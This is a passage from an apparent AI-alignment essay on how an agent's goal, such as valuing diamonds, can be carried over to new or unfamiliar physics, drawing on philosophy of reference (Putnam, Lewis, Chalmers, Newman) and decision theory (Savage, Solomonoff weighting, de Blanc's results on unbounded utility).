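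A value defined over statements has to be extended as the agent learns. Benson-Tilsen argues that if an agent's way of making decisions does not extend to its new ways of thinking, other values will direct that thinking and eventually replace the agent's original way of making decisions. Similarly, if a parliament cannot understand a powerful new technology, people with other aims may use the technology to take power from it.

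When a concept splits and coherence does not determine how to value the resulting kinds, a process could. The designers would specify who decides how much each kind of diamond is worth, and by what procedure, without having to set the amounts in advance. Benson-Tilsen calls values that create or revise other values "metavalues", and gives the example of an agent that regards its own goals as its makers' flawed attempt to express something better. If such an agent encountered the two kinds of diamond, it would try to work out what its makers had been aiming at and would not treat the old number as final.

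This proposal fixes the procedure but not its results. The essay supports it with examples rather than a formal model, so it is hard to say how reliably a procedure would keep working as the agent's concepts changed. The procedure's own terms can also become ambiguous. For example, a rule that gives each member of parliament one vote is clear while members are human beings. If new technology could copy a member exactly, the rule would not determine whether the two copies had one vote or two, and the parliament would have to settle that before it could count votes on anything else.

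## What counts as the same valued thing in a world with other laws

With De Blanc's map, the search procedures, the glider encoding and the averaging rule, someone still has to decide which things in a new world should inherit an old value. Philosophers of language have long discussed the similar question of what a word such as "water" or "gold" applies to when its users do not know what water or gold really is. Some hold that the word applies to the substance people first used it for, wherever that substance occurs. Others hold that it applies to whatever plays the same role in a given world. Sceptics hold that nothing settles the matter. Each position has different implications for what designers should take "diamond" to mean for an agent that does not know its physics.

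### The same substance

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost identical to Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and English speakers there call it "water", but it is a different compound, which Putnam labels XYZ. Putnam argues that XYZ is not water, and was not water even in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about "water" at that time, yet their words applied to different liquids. So what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the word applies to.

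According to Putnam, someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the liquid in the glass. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work, and later work can overturn the answer. The definition applies only if the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people call water. If it holds gin, a "fallback" condition applies instead.

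This leaves two ways to apply the word to other possible worlds:

- Something in a world is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in that world*.
- Something in a world is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in the actual world*.

Putnam defends the second reading. He adopts Saul Kripke's term and calls "water" *rigid*, meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything. If water is in fact H₂O, then no possible world contains water that is not H₂O, although people could have misleading evidence about this.

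The designers of AIXI-atomic, the agent that could believe only in classical atoms, could have used this idea by showing the agent some stones and telling it to value whatever is the same substance as these, without mentioning atoms. In Putnam's example, Archimedes might have accepted as gold a piece of metal that modern tests show is not gold. On Putnam's view, the Greek word for gold never applied to that piece, because Archimedes meant metal with the same hidden structure as ordinary local gold. In the same way, "diamond consists of indivisible atoms" would have been a mistaken theory about the stones, and the agent could have dropped the theory and kept the goal. In *Is Semantics Possible*, Putnam (1970) adds that finding a substance's essential nature is a job for scientific theory, not for the analysis of language. A machine that is good at physics could do that job itself.

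Putnam counts liquids in two worlds as the same if they share the important physical properties, with each liquid judged in its own world. This test is simple enough to apply when both worlds have the same laws, but harder when the laws differ. Suppose another world has atoms with six protons that form only two bonds each, so that they match our carbon in proton number but not in chemistry. In our world the two always go together, so no chemist has had to decide which is more important, and the answer may well depend on what one wants carbon for.

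*Externalism without Essentialism* argues that, unless substances have essences, Putnam's theory can't support the verdict that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water. The paper rejects essences as incompatible with how scientists actually classify things, and Putnam himself later moved away from Kripke's view that substances have them. Some people never shared the verdict and would say that Twin Earth has a second kind of water. If the paper is right, designers who point at a stone can't rely on nature to determine the one correct relation of sameness.

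### The same role

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, starts from the theory that introduces a word. Suppose a theory introduces "diamond" and "adamantine bond" together. It states that diamond lies in certain mines, scratches glass and burns in oxygen, and that adamantine bonds hold it together. Replace the two new terms with the variables *x* and *y*, and leave older words such as "glass" and "scratches" with their usual meanings. The result is a formula, T[*x*, *y*], that some pairs of things may satisfy. "Diamond" then means:

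the *x* that, together with some *y*, forms the only pair that satisfies T[*x*, *y*]

If no pair satisfies the formula, the word names nothing. That happened to "phlogiston", chemists' word for a substance they once thought burning things gave off. Lewis makes an exception for a theory that is only slightly wrong. Its terms can name the things that come nearest to satisfying it, if they come near enough. In 1970, Lewis says that the word also names nothing if several pairs satisfy the formula, because a good theory should single out its subject. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he says instead that such a word refers equally to each candidate.

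The difference between those two rules would matter to an agent. If a world contains 30 tonnes of one substance and 50 tonnes of another, and both play the diamond role perfectly, then it contains no diamond under the earlier rule, but either 30 or 50 tonnes under the later one, with nothing to determine which.

Lewis's method is attractive for anyone who wants values to survive new physics. Lewis argues that a link such as "diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms" may follow from the new theory by itself, whereas most philosophers of science thought it was an extra hypothesis, which scientists adopt because it makes their theories simpler overall. If the new theory implies that carbon lattices and nothing else satisfy T, then diamond is a carbon lattice by definition, and the agent doesn't have to decide separately how to rebind its goal. However, this requires the old theory to survive intact,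 and Lewis says that new theories more commonly show the old one to be partly false. The agent then has to rely on the exception for near misses, and someone has to specify how closely a near miss must satisfy T.

The same method works for minds. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis defines an experience as whatever state occupies a certain causal role, including specified links to things such as sensory stimuli. Pain in a creature with alien physics would be whatever state played the role that pain plays in us. This seems a better guide to what matters about suffering than a rule that requires human nerve fibres. Causal role seems a worse guide to what matters about a wedding ring, since many people would feel cheated by a perfect imitation.

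### Tables in a simulation

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that people who discover they have spent their whole lives in a computer simulation should conclude three things: physical processes consist of computations at a deeper level, beings outside their space and time created those computations, and their own minds are also outside that space and time but interact with the physical processes in it. (If computation is enough to produce a mind, the simulation can include the minds and the third claim is unnecessary.) These conclusions don't imply that their world was a fraud or that there are no tables. They would have learned something surprising about what tables consist of, as people did from quantum mechanics.

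Chalmers uses two principles to answer the objection that a simulated table is not a table. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie real physics. The second is that it doesn't matter what carries out the computation or why somebody built it. The computation must also have the right causal connection to people's experiences, so a simulation with nobody connected to it is only a simulation.

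AIXI-atomic stopped caring about the diamonds in mines once it came to believe they were data in a giant computer. An agent that reasoned as Chalmers does would have concluded that the diamonds had always been made of data, and would have kept mining them.

How long the connection has lasted also matters. If someone moved you into a simulated Las Vegas yesterday, you would be wrong to say "I am in Las Vegas", because your words still refer to places in the world you came from. If the account also applies to machines, an agent trained entirely inside a simulator would mean simulated stones by "diamond", and it might not value physical diamonds after its release.

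In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers (2024) replies to the philosophers Terence Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who deny that the objects in a lifelong simulation would be real. Even if Chalmers is right that they would be, a real object can still lack something people valued in it. He accepts that if the simulation started recently, its inhabitants are wrong about the past. Someone who prized a diamond for being a billion years old would then have a real diamond, but one much younger than they believed.

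### One rule, different results

Two-dimensional semantics makes much of this disagreement precise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* explains, it uses possible worlds in two ways. One can suppose that a world is the actual one and ask what a word then refers to, or hold the actual world fixed and ask what the word picks out in another possible world. Chalmers expresses the difference in grammar. If I *am* in a simulation, my hair consists of bits, but if I *had been* in one, I would have had no hair, only virtual hair.

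Take two worlds. In Carbon World, the hard, clear stones in the mines are crystals of carbon. In Zed World, they consist of another substance, Z, while crystals of carbon are soft and black. On Putnam's view, "diamond" behaves like this:

| | picks out in Carbon World | picks out in Zed World |
|---|---|---|
| if Carbon World is actual | carbon crystals | carbon crystals |
| if Zed World is actual | Z | Z |

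If "diamond" simply meant whatever plays the diamond role in each world, both rows would read "carbon crystals, Z".

The two tables differ only off the diagonal. Where the row and column name the same world, both list carbon crystals for Carbon World and Z for Zed World. An agent that does not know its physics is trying to find out which world is actual, so it needs only the diagonal entries. It can use a single rule, such as "the substance that the hard, clear stones around here actually consist of", and let its discoveries determine what the rule refers to. Its goal has not changed if the substance turns out to be Z.

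Suppose the agent gives Carbon World a probability of 70% and Zed World 30%. A mine would yield 100 of the local stones in either world, and a laboratory would make 80 carbon crystals in either. The designers might write "carbon" into the utility function because they are sure they live in Carbon World. The plans are then worth

mine: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

laboratory: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 80 = 80

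and the agent builds the laboratory. With the rule about local stones, the mine is worth 100 and the laboratory 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56, so the agent digs. If the designers chose carbon only because they thought the stones consisted of it, the second agent is doing what they wanted.

So for an agent that cares only about its own world, the choice between substance and role matters much less than it seems. The choice does matter if the agent also cares about worlds it knows it doesn't live in, as it would with a utility function over all mathematical structures. Such an agent, knowing it lives in Carbon World, must still decide whether the Z in Zed World is worth anything, and the two positions give opposite answers.

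The framework does not supply the rule. The philosopher Frank Jackson thinks people already have such rules and can discover them by considering imaginary cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics answer that people use the word "water" competently without any rule that would identify water in every possible world, and that reflection may only reveal their present, fallible assumptions. Jackson's examples include two candidate rules for "water". One picks out the chemical kind that is clear, drinkable and falls as rain, and the other picks out the kind that mainly caused the community's past uses of the word. The corresponding rules for "diamond" agree about our world, as far as anyone knows, but not about a world in which most of the stones people had ever called diamonds were paste. Designers would have to choose between the rules before knowing which kind of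 world the agent is in.

### Rules that anything satisfies

A designer who wanted a rule for every possible physics would go too far by removing everything that belongs to ours, including the names of particles and forces, and keeping only the pattern. The mathematician Max Newman showed why in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), a response to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the external world, and nothing about the qualities of the things in it. Newman first defines two systems as having the same structure if one can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a map with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances.

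Newman then points out that any collection with the right number of members can have any structure, so if we say only that the world has a certain structure, we specify no more than how many things it contains. Suppose a diamond has a million atoms and a pile of sand has a million grains. We can number the atoms and the grains, and call two grains "linked" whenever the atoms with the same numbers share a bond. The sand then has the structure of diamond under the relation "linked". If an agent's goal is only that things form a diamond lattice under some relation, a beach already satisfies it many times over.

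Russell accepted that he had been wrong about structure in an April 1928 letter to Newman, listed in BRACERS (2011), the online catalogue of his correspondence. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends a way out of Newman's objection in which a relation is more than a list of the pairs it holds between. "Shares a bond with" and "has the same number as a bonded atom" would then be different relations even if they linked the same things. Chalmers also requires more than bare structure, because a world must have the right causal pattern and the right connection to experience. Numbering the grains of sand does not meet the causal requirement, because it does not make them influence each other.

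Lewis also had a way to rule out most of the unwanted matches. Only the new terms become variables, while old words such as "bigger than" keep their meanings even for unfamiliar things. This works well as long as the old words still apply. In the Game of Life there is no glass and nothing scratches anything, so a role described in terms of scratching glass gives the agent little to look for.

Newman's point applies in full if every word needs interpreting at once. This is the core of Putnam's "model-theoretic argument", which Lewis restates to attack it. Suppose that words get their meanings only because we intend our whole theory to come out true. Almost any consistent theory is true of almost any world with enough things in it, under some matching of words to things. A theory that passed every test could then hardly be false. Applied to an agent, the argument implies that the statement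 "there are a billion tonnes of diamond" is already true of the agent's world under some interpretation, and that nothing makes this interpretation wrong.

The natural reply is that "diamond" must refer to something with the right causal link to our use of the word. Putnam answers that this is just more theory, because the sentence about causal links also needs interpreting, and "causes" is as easy to reinterpret as "diamond". Lewis thinks this misreads the requirement, which is that the interpretation must in fact respect causal links, not that it must make a sentence about them come out true. For example, adding a line about cameras to an agent's text gives us one more line to interpret, but pointing the agent's camera at a stone connects the agent to that stone whatever the text contains.

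Lewis himself prefers a constraint on the things referred to. Most classes are arbitrary jumbles, but a few, the natural ones, follow real similarities and differences. Lewis's example of a jumble is an object made up of some coffee, the ink in a sentence, a sparrow and a left shoe. We can refer to this object, but it is a poor candidate for the meaning of a word. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural one than green things. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and using natural classes. "Tiger" therefore means tigers rather than animals that look like tigers from a distance.

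Bas van Fraassen, in an article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this position "anti-nominalism" because it holds that nature itself divides classes into natural and arbitrary ones. Williams (2005) argues that the proposal is well motivated but has severe limitations. Even if nature does divide classes this way, nothing guarantees that the things people value form natural classes, and "wedding ring" and "home" surely don't. Weighting decodings by their complexity and looking for natural latents are both meant to give an agent a usable substitute for naturalness, but both can favour a tidy category over the one people care about.

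Radical doubt about reference is hard to take seriously for a word as ordinary as "stone". Lewis distinguishes it from moderate indeterminacy, in which a word has two or three good candidate referents with much in common, and he considers the moderate kind undeniable. We should expect moderate indeterminacy in worlds with other laws, and it could still change which plan an agent chooses.

### The challenge to a unique extension

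One participant in the 2010 discussion of Dai's proposals doubted that human goals extend to all mathematical structures in only one way. The participant also predicted that tiny differences in how someone framed the problem could lead that person to act completely differently. The participant expected only a decision theory that kept a notion of the real world to be relatively unique, because it would stay closest to the ideas people started with.

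The table for Carbon World and Zed World supports both parts of this claim. When an agent treats each world as possibly its own, it can tie its goal to the stones around it, and the substance and role readings agree. When it considers worlds it does not inhabit, it has no surroundings there to tie the goal to. Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could defend the distinction between real and hypothetical worlds. If that is right, the exception disappears and the challenge applies in every case.

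### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Some questions about the meaning of an old word remain open even when all the facts are known. One is whether carbon-14, the radioactive form, counts as carbon. It decays into nitrogen, so a diamond made entirely of it would lose half its carbon in about 5,700 years. A jeweller might not care, but someone who wanted diamonds to last forever would care a great deal. The definition in the *Diamond maximizer* entry includes carbon-14, but it was written with knowledge of neutrons, and a definition from 1900 doesn't settle the question.

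People face a similar question about chimpanzees. Our concern for one another developed around whole human minds, and for most purposes "person" had clear boundaries. Then we learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, with smaller frontal cortices, and they show empathy and plan ahead but do not use recursive language. Suppose someone rewrites "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, so that a machine can apply it in a world it models in those terms. Whether chimpanzees are persons then depends on which regions and abilities are on the list. Choosing the list therefore settles how much a chimpanzee's suffering counts, even though the rewriting looks like a technical change of vocabulary.

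Defining a valued thing by its substance or by its role still leaves a choice about what counts as the same thing. If "person" means the same kind of thing as the people around us, the kind could be the species, the great apes, or anything that can feel, since every human being belongs to all three. If it means whatever plays a certain role, someone has to decide whether the role includes grammar. Knowing more physics or neuroscience would make the options more precise but wouldn't settle which is right. A programmer who thinks of rebinding as translation may therefore make a moral decision without noticing.

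### Whether "good" behaves like "water"

Instead of listing substances, a specification might tell the agent to do what is good. Some moral philosophers thought that "good" could work as "water" does, by referring to whatever natural property guides people's use of the word. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do, to assess actions and to decide what to do. In the story, the property that guides the use of these words on Earth has to do with the consequences of actions, while on Moral Twin Earth it has to do with duties that hold whatever the consequences. The twins also feel guilt slightly more readily than we do, and sympathy slightly less.

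If "right" worked like "water", the two peoples would be talking about different things. A visitor from Earth who heard the twins call it right to keep a harmful promise would have no reason to object, just as a chemist has no reason to object when people call XYZ "water". Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result. The visitor and the twins disagree about what is right, so their words must share a meaning that does not come from the guiding property.

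The argument is not conclusive, because people can be in conflict about what to do without sharing the meaning of any word, as when two families want the same campsite. But the argument shows a risk in specifying values by pointing at samples. An agent told to pursue whatever property guides its makers' use of "good" would lock in their temperament along with their values, and it would treat a moral objection from people with a different temperament as being about a different subject.

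Chalmers calls some words, such as "friend", "action" and "philosopher", "semantically neutral" because their reference does not change from one environment to another, as that of "water" and "hair" does. A person in a simulation has virtual hair, but has friends in exactly our sense. Chalmers also includes many words for mental states and causes in this category. If the words that matter most to human values are semantically neutral, a change of physics threatens them less than it threatens "diamond". An agent would not need to discover what friendship consists of in its world before valuing it there, though it would still have to recognize it.

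### Diamond in four worlds

We can now compare the positions on four worlds. The first is made of quarks, like ours. In the second, matter is continuous, so there are no atoms to count and the agent has to measure diamond by weight or volume. The third is a lifelong simulation. The fourth has no solids, only gases and liquids.

The last case is the hardest because the thing the goal refers to may not exist. Pärnpuu calls such goals "warrantless" and compares them to an order to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Assigning zero value was a mistake for AIXI-atomic, which ignored diamonds that existed, but it is not obviously a mistake here. If diamonds cannot exist, an agent that wants only diamonds has no reason to prefer one action to another. Pärnpuu's example of a Christian who loses her faith suggests that an agent with a richer set of values could still have reasons to act.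 She may keep helping the poor because she finds that she still cares about it, though she now justifies it differently.

The table assumes that the designers taught "diamond" with sample stones. It gives two verdicts for the substance position, one for an agent that lives in the world in question and one for an agent that lives in another world, where the stones are made of indivisible carbon atoms.

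| World | Substance, if the agent lives there | Substance, if the agent lives elsewhere | Role | No settled fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarks | The stones are diamond and consist partly of quarks | Not diamond, if having smaller parts is an important difference | Diamond | Calling them diamond is natural but optional, and carbon-14 is still undecided |
| Continuous matter | Diamond is whatever continuous stuff the samples share | Not diamond | Diamond, if one stuff is hard and clear and does the rest | Weight and volume give different amounts, and neither is the correct one |
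| Lifelong simulation | Diamond, made of bits | Virtual diamond only | Diamond, if "scratches glass" covers simulated glass | Depends on a choice about whether simulated things count |
| No solids | Whatever one kind of thing produced the sample images, or else a fallback | None | None, unless something comes near enough | Any answer is a new decision about what to value |

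## Choosing before the physics is known and weighing one world against another

The comparison of the mine and the laboratory in Carbon World and Zed World assumed that a stone made of Z is worth exactly as much as a stone made of carbon. The rule about local stones does not imply this, because it determines what counts as diamond in each world but not how much a unit in one world is worth compared with a unit in the other. An agent that has to act before it knows its physics needs a way to settle both questions.

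### An exchange rate between worlds

Suppose world A has a probability of 0.9 and world B has a probability of 0.1. Action *x* makes 10 units of diamond in A and nothing in B. Action *y* makes nothing in A and 200 units of diamond's counterpart in B. If a unit of diamond is worth 1 and a unit of the counterpart is worth *c*, the actions are worth

*x*: 0.9 × 10 = 9

*y*: 0.1 × 200 × *c* = 20*c*

So *y* is better only if *c* exceeds 0.45. If the agent values the counterpart as highly as diamond, *y* scores 20 and *x* scores 9. If it values the counterpart a tenth as much as diamond, *y* scores 2 and *x* still scores 9.

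A change in probability can cancel a change in *c*. If *q* is the probability of B, *y* wins when *c* × *q*/(1 − *q*) is more than 1/20, so only the product of *c* and the odds of B matters. An agent with *c* = 0.45 that gives B odds of 1 to 9 is indifferent between the actions, and so is an agent with *c* = 0.9 that gives B odds of 1 to 18. The two agents would rank every plan for the two worlds the same way, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them choose, just as nobody could tell whether AIXI-atomic lacked belief or lacked concern.

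Now suppose the agent can test which world it is in before it acts. It will choose *x* in A and, as long as *c* is positive, *y* in B, for an average value of 9 + 20*c*. Without the test it gets the larger of 9 and 20*c*, so the test is worth the smaller, min(9, 20*c*).

| *c* | Best without the test | With the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 (*x*) | 9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 (*x*) | 11 | 2 |
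| 0.45 | 9 (either) | 18 | 9 |
| 1 | 20 (*y*) | 29 | 9 |

If B has no meaning for an agent, the agent sets *c* to zero and would give up nothing to learn its physics, because it will do *x* whatever the test result. For other agents, a test that requires little sacrifice makes the choice much easier, because once they know which world they are in, they need to know only whether *c* is positive.

### Savage's fixed prizes

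The usual foundation for expected utility, from a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage, does not allow for a number like *c*. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, Savage begins with a set of states, which describe everything outside the agent's control, and a set of consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a probability for every set of states and a utility for every consequence. Utility depends only on the consequence, so a consequence has to be worth the same in every state.

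Savage needs this requirement to infer probabilities from preferences. If someone would rather win a prize if it rains than if it stays dry, they presumably think rain is more likely. The inference fails if the prize is an umbrella, because an umbrella is worth more when it rains. It also fails for an agent with *c* = 0.45, which is indifferent between 1 unit of diamond in A and 20 units of the counterpart in B. An observer who assumed that all units had the same value would conclude that the agent gave B a probability of 1/21, or about 5%, when it actually gives B 10%.

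Ordinary bets can fail in the same way. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that a bet on hyperinflation is a bad measure of how likely someone thinks it is, because ten dollars would buy very little if they won. A better prize would be a new happy planet, so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. This prize still fails for a bet on whether we live in a simulation, since it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. Bets on the laws of physics have a similar problem, because some laws may not allow planets.

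Savage's derivation also assumes that for every consequence there is an act that produces it in every state. One such act would produce a unit of diamond whatever the physics, but if B has no carbon, that act is hard even to describe. Designers could instead define the consequence as "something as good as a unit of diamond", but they would need *c* to know how much of the counterpart that was. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework does not require such acts, but preferences in it usually do not determine a single set of probabilities.

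### Small worlds and large ones

Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", according to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore 2017). *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs that Savage quoted. An agent in a small world can always look before it leaps, but in a large world there are some bridges it cannot cross until it comes to them.

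A decision-maker cannot turn a large world into a small one by listing more possibilities. *A Note on States and Acts* describes a way to build a set of states that covers every way the uncertainty in a decision could be resolved. This set is still a small world in Savage's sense, because it depends on the actions and consequences the decision-maker considered relevant at the time.

The example of A and B is also a small world, because it assumes that somebody has already reduced physics to two theories, worked out what each action would produce, and picked out something in B as diamond's counterpart. A chemist in 1900 could not have done this for quantum field theory.

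One participant in a debate about very large utilities was happy to use probabilities to judge whether a shop has milk, but much less happy to do so for whether reality is the Game of Life or a quantum multiverse. That caution seems reasonable, but it does not give us another way to choose between *x* and *y*.

### What the weights on worlds measure

If only the product of probability and value affects choices, one may ask whether the two are really separate. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four things that the weights on possible worlds could represent:

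- beliefs about which world is real, if only one is
- beliefs about which world one is in, if all of them are real
- how real each world is, if some are more real than others
- how much one cares about each world, if all of them are real

The essay's main objection to all four readings is that the weights seem arbitrary. Before making any observations, an agent knows nothing about any process that makes one world real or gives some worlds more reality than others. If every world is real, the agent has no reason to expect to be in one rather than another, but it cannot give infinitely many worlds equal weights that add up to 1. The author leans towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but admits that this may only add another hard problem to those already called "values".

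On the first three readings, an agent can be wrong to give B a probability of 0.1. On the fourth, its concern for a unit of the counterpart in B is a single number, such as 0.045, and splitting that number into a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0.45 is a matter of convention. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* defends the fourth reading with the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. On this reading, believing that about the coin means caring nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. The essay argues that we need not conclude that people with different beliefs are never mistaken and merely care about different futures, although this seems to follow.

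One reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objected that if the weights do not describe any fact, people might as well choose weights on which everything turns out as they wish. The author replied that people do not choose what they care about, just as they do not decide to give every outcome infinite utility. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about simple, orderly worlds. This is a good answer for people, who already care about some things more than others, but it is less helpful to designers, who have to give a machine its weights and, on this reading, have no fact to check them against.

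Philosophers of quantum mechanics have a similar disagreement about the theory that every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Some argue that an observer who knew the whole state of the universe would still be uncertain which branch they were in, and derive the usual quantum probabilities from that uncertainty. Others say there is nothing to be uncertain about and treat the probabilities as degrees of concern for one's future branches. Both sides arrive at the same probabilities, but one defender of the second view concedes that it makes one of the axioms used to derive them less plausible. So how a person interprets the weights can affect which weights they have reason to accept, even if it does not affect how they use them.

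### Simplicity as a rule and simplicity as a limit

The Solomonoff measure is the usual candidate for a neutral set of weights, but it depends on the choice of universal machine. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asks where the information in that choice comes from if the weights are supposed to represent complete ignorance. The same question arises for any sensible expectations that evolution built into our genes if evolution works like learning from evidence, because it would also have needed weights to start from.

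Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. On a sufficiently contrived machine, a very short program can encode the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door, so the friend's estimate is correct relative to that machine. Enough evidence would overcome the effect of the choice of machine, but Matolcsi points out that people have to use the evidence they have to decide whether to open the door.

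Even a small change matters in the example of A and B. If another machine shortens B's program by three bits relative to A's, the odds of B rise from 1:9 to 8:9, and *y* wins when *c* exceeds about 0.056 instead of 0.45.

If simplicity also determines the weights of places within a world, people could make their own location count for more by making it easier to describe, for instance by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe. Other civilizations would then have a reason to build larger ones. In a later essay, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi refuses to care more about people because they live near an obelisk, and treats the weights as personal values that no formula has to capture. The example is a strong objection to the view that simplicity determines how real things are, because it is hard to believe a monument could make the people around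 it more real.

One commenter on the glider maximizer suggested that the Solomonoff measure may limit how much an agent can care about a world without determining how much it should care. Mathematically, an agent whose own weighting takes *K* bits to write down can give no world more than about 2<sup>*K*</sup> times its Solomonoff weight, but it can choose any weight below that. The second exactly 10<sup>100</sup> seconds after the beginning takes only a few bits to specify, while a typical second from the same era takes about 332, so the measure gives the first far more weight. The commenter saw no reason to care far more about a moment because its date is a round number.

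This third position seems the most defensible, because it explains why a finite agent must neglect most complicated worlds without claiming that simplicity is what matters. But it leaves designers even more to decide than the other two do.

### Worlds that permit vastly more

Suppose B's physics allowed *y* to make 200 million units instead of 200. With *c* = 1, *y* would be better than *x* even if B had a probability of only one in a million, because *y* would be worth 200 and *x* about 10. An agent that simply adds up diamonds can therefore act on whichever physics permits the most diamond, even if that physics is very unlikely.

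Giving less weight to complicated worlds does not prevent this. A program for a world with a googolplex times as much room might be only 40 bits longer than the original. Those extra bits would reduce the world's weight by a factor of about a trillion, which is tiny compared with a googolplex.

The problem can be worse than domination by one extreme world. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that, for some agents, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. The proof applies to an agent whose utility function is defined over endless sequences of perceptions. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a lower limit for that probability from the environment's description. Its utility has no upper limit, and for any amount, however large, a program can confirm from the start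 of some sequences that they are worth at least that much.

1. For any number *m*, a program can find an opening series of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least *m*.
2. Any program that prints a number therefore yields an environment. The environment repeats what the agent has already seen, runs the program, and then shows the agent perceptions worth at least the number printed, whatever the agent does.
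3. Let *L*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints. *L* exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
4. The lower limits on the environments' probabilities shrink only at a computable rate. So for infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1, and the sum never settles on a finite value.

The St. Petersburg lottery is a simpler case with the same result. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so that value is infinite.

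The difference in value between *x* and *y* is not definite either, even if these environments cancel out of the comparison because they ignore what the agent does. Other environments show the rewarding perceptions only if the agent chooses *x*, and others only if it chooses *y*. The same reasoning applies to both kinds.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already established the related result that, in a simpler setting, a computable utility function has finite expected values if and only if it is bounded, meaning that every outcome's utility lies within some fixed range.

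De Blanc lists four possible solutions, one of which is to give the utility function a different domain. De Blanc considers the restriction to perceptions perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, likening it to saying that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. The theorem does not cover a function that counts diamonds in the world, but the danger remains if short programs can produce histories with enormous numbers of diamonds. The glider maximizer avoids this danger only because its discount for later ticks keeps the total below a fixed limit.

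Another way to keep expected values finite is to use an uncomputable utility function. For example, an agent that valued a sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity would have unbounded utility but finite expected values. An agent could also consider fewer environments, though it would then have no values for the worlds it left out. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees finite expected values.

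Wyeth and Hutter derive a bound on utility in a different way. They prove that their generalized version of AIXI has an optimal policy if its utility function is continuous, which means that events late enough in a history can change that history's utility only slightly. When the number of possible actions and percepts is finite, every continuous utility function is bounded.

### Whether to bound utility

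Later arguments against unbounded utility do not depend on the Solomonoff measure. Suppose someone holds a ticket for the St. Petersburg lottery, which has infinite expected value. Any prize they win will be finite, so they will want to exchange it for even a half chance of a new ticket. Since they know this beforehand, they might as well make the exchange before the draw. A half chance of a ticket then seems as good as a ticket, and by the same reasoning so does a one-in-a-million chance.

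*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* turns puzzles of this kind into theorems about how an agent ranks gambles. One of them shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- A mixture of a better gamble and a worse one ranks between the two.
- Utilities are unbounded in both directions.
- If the agent is indifferent between a gamble and each of several others, it is also indifferent between that gamble and any mixture of the others.

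The theorem does not assume that the agent calculates expected values, so a better way to compare infinite averages would not be enough to avoid its conclusion.

A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* defended unbounded utilities, provided that extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough for the averages to be finite. This condition still holds after an agent learns from evidence or combines a finite number of gambles. The theorem also needs infinite combinations, which another participant did not accept. The other side replied that our actual uncertainty already resembles the St. Petersburg lottery. Universes with unimaginably more people than ours do not seem unimaginably less likely, and it would be strange if rationality required us to be almost certain that they do not exist.

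For an agent that has to take every possible physics seriously, the reply is the stronger argument. De Blanc's theorem shows that the commenter's condition fails for a wide class of unbounded utility functions if every computable environment gets a probability of the usual kind. Designers who want unbounded utility would have to give some environments much less probability than their simplicity suggests, only because the stakes in them are high.

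Bounding utility has drawbacks too. Suppose an agent's utility for making *n* units is 1 − e<sup>−*n*/100</sup>, which can never exceed 1, and let *c* be 1. Then *x* is worth 0.0856 and *y* is worth 0.0865, which is almost the same. However much room B has, *y* can never be worth more than 0.1, which is the protection the designers wanted. But which option is worth more depends on the scale, here 100, and nothing about diamonds determines the scale. With a scale of 10, *x* is worth 0.57 and *y* is worth 0.10. With a scale of 1,000, *x* is worth 0.009 and *y* is worth 0.018.

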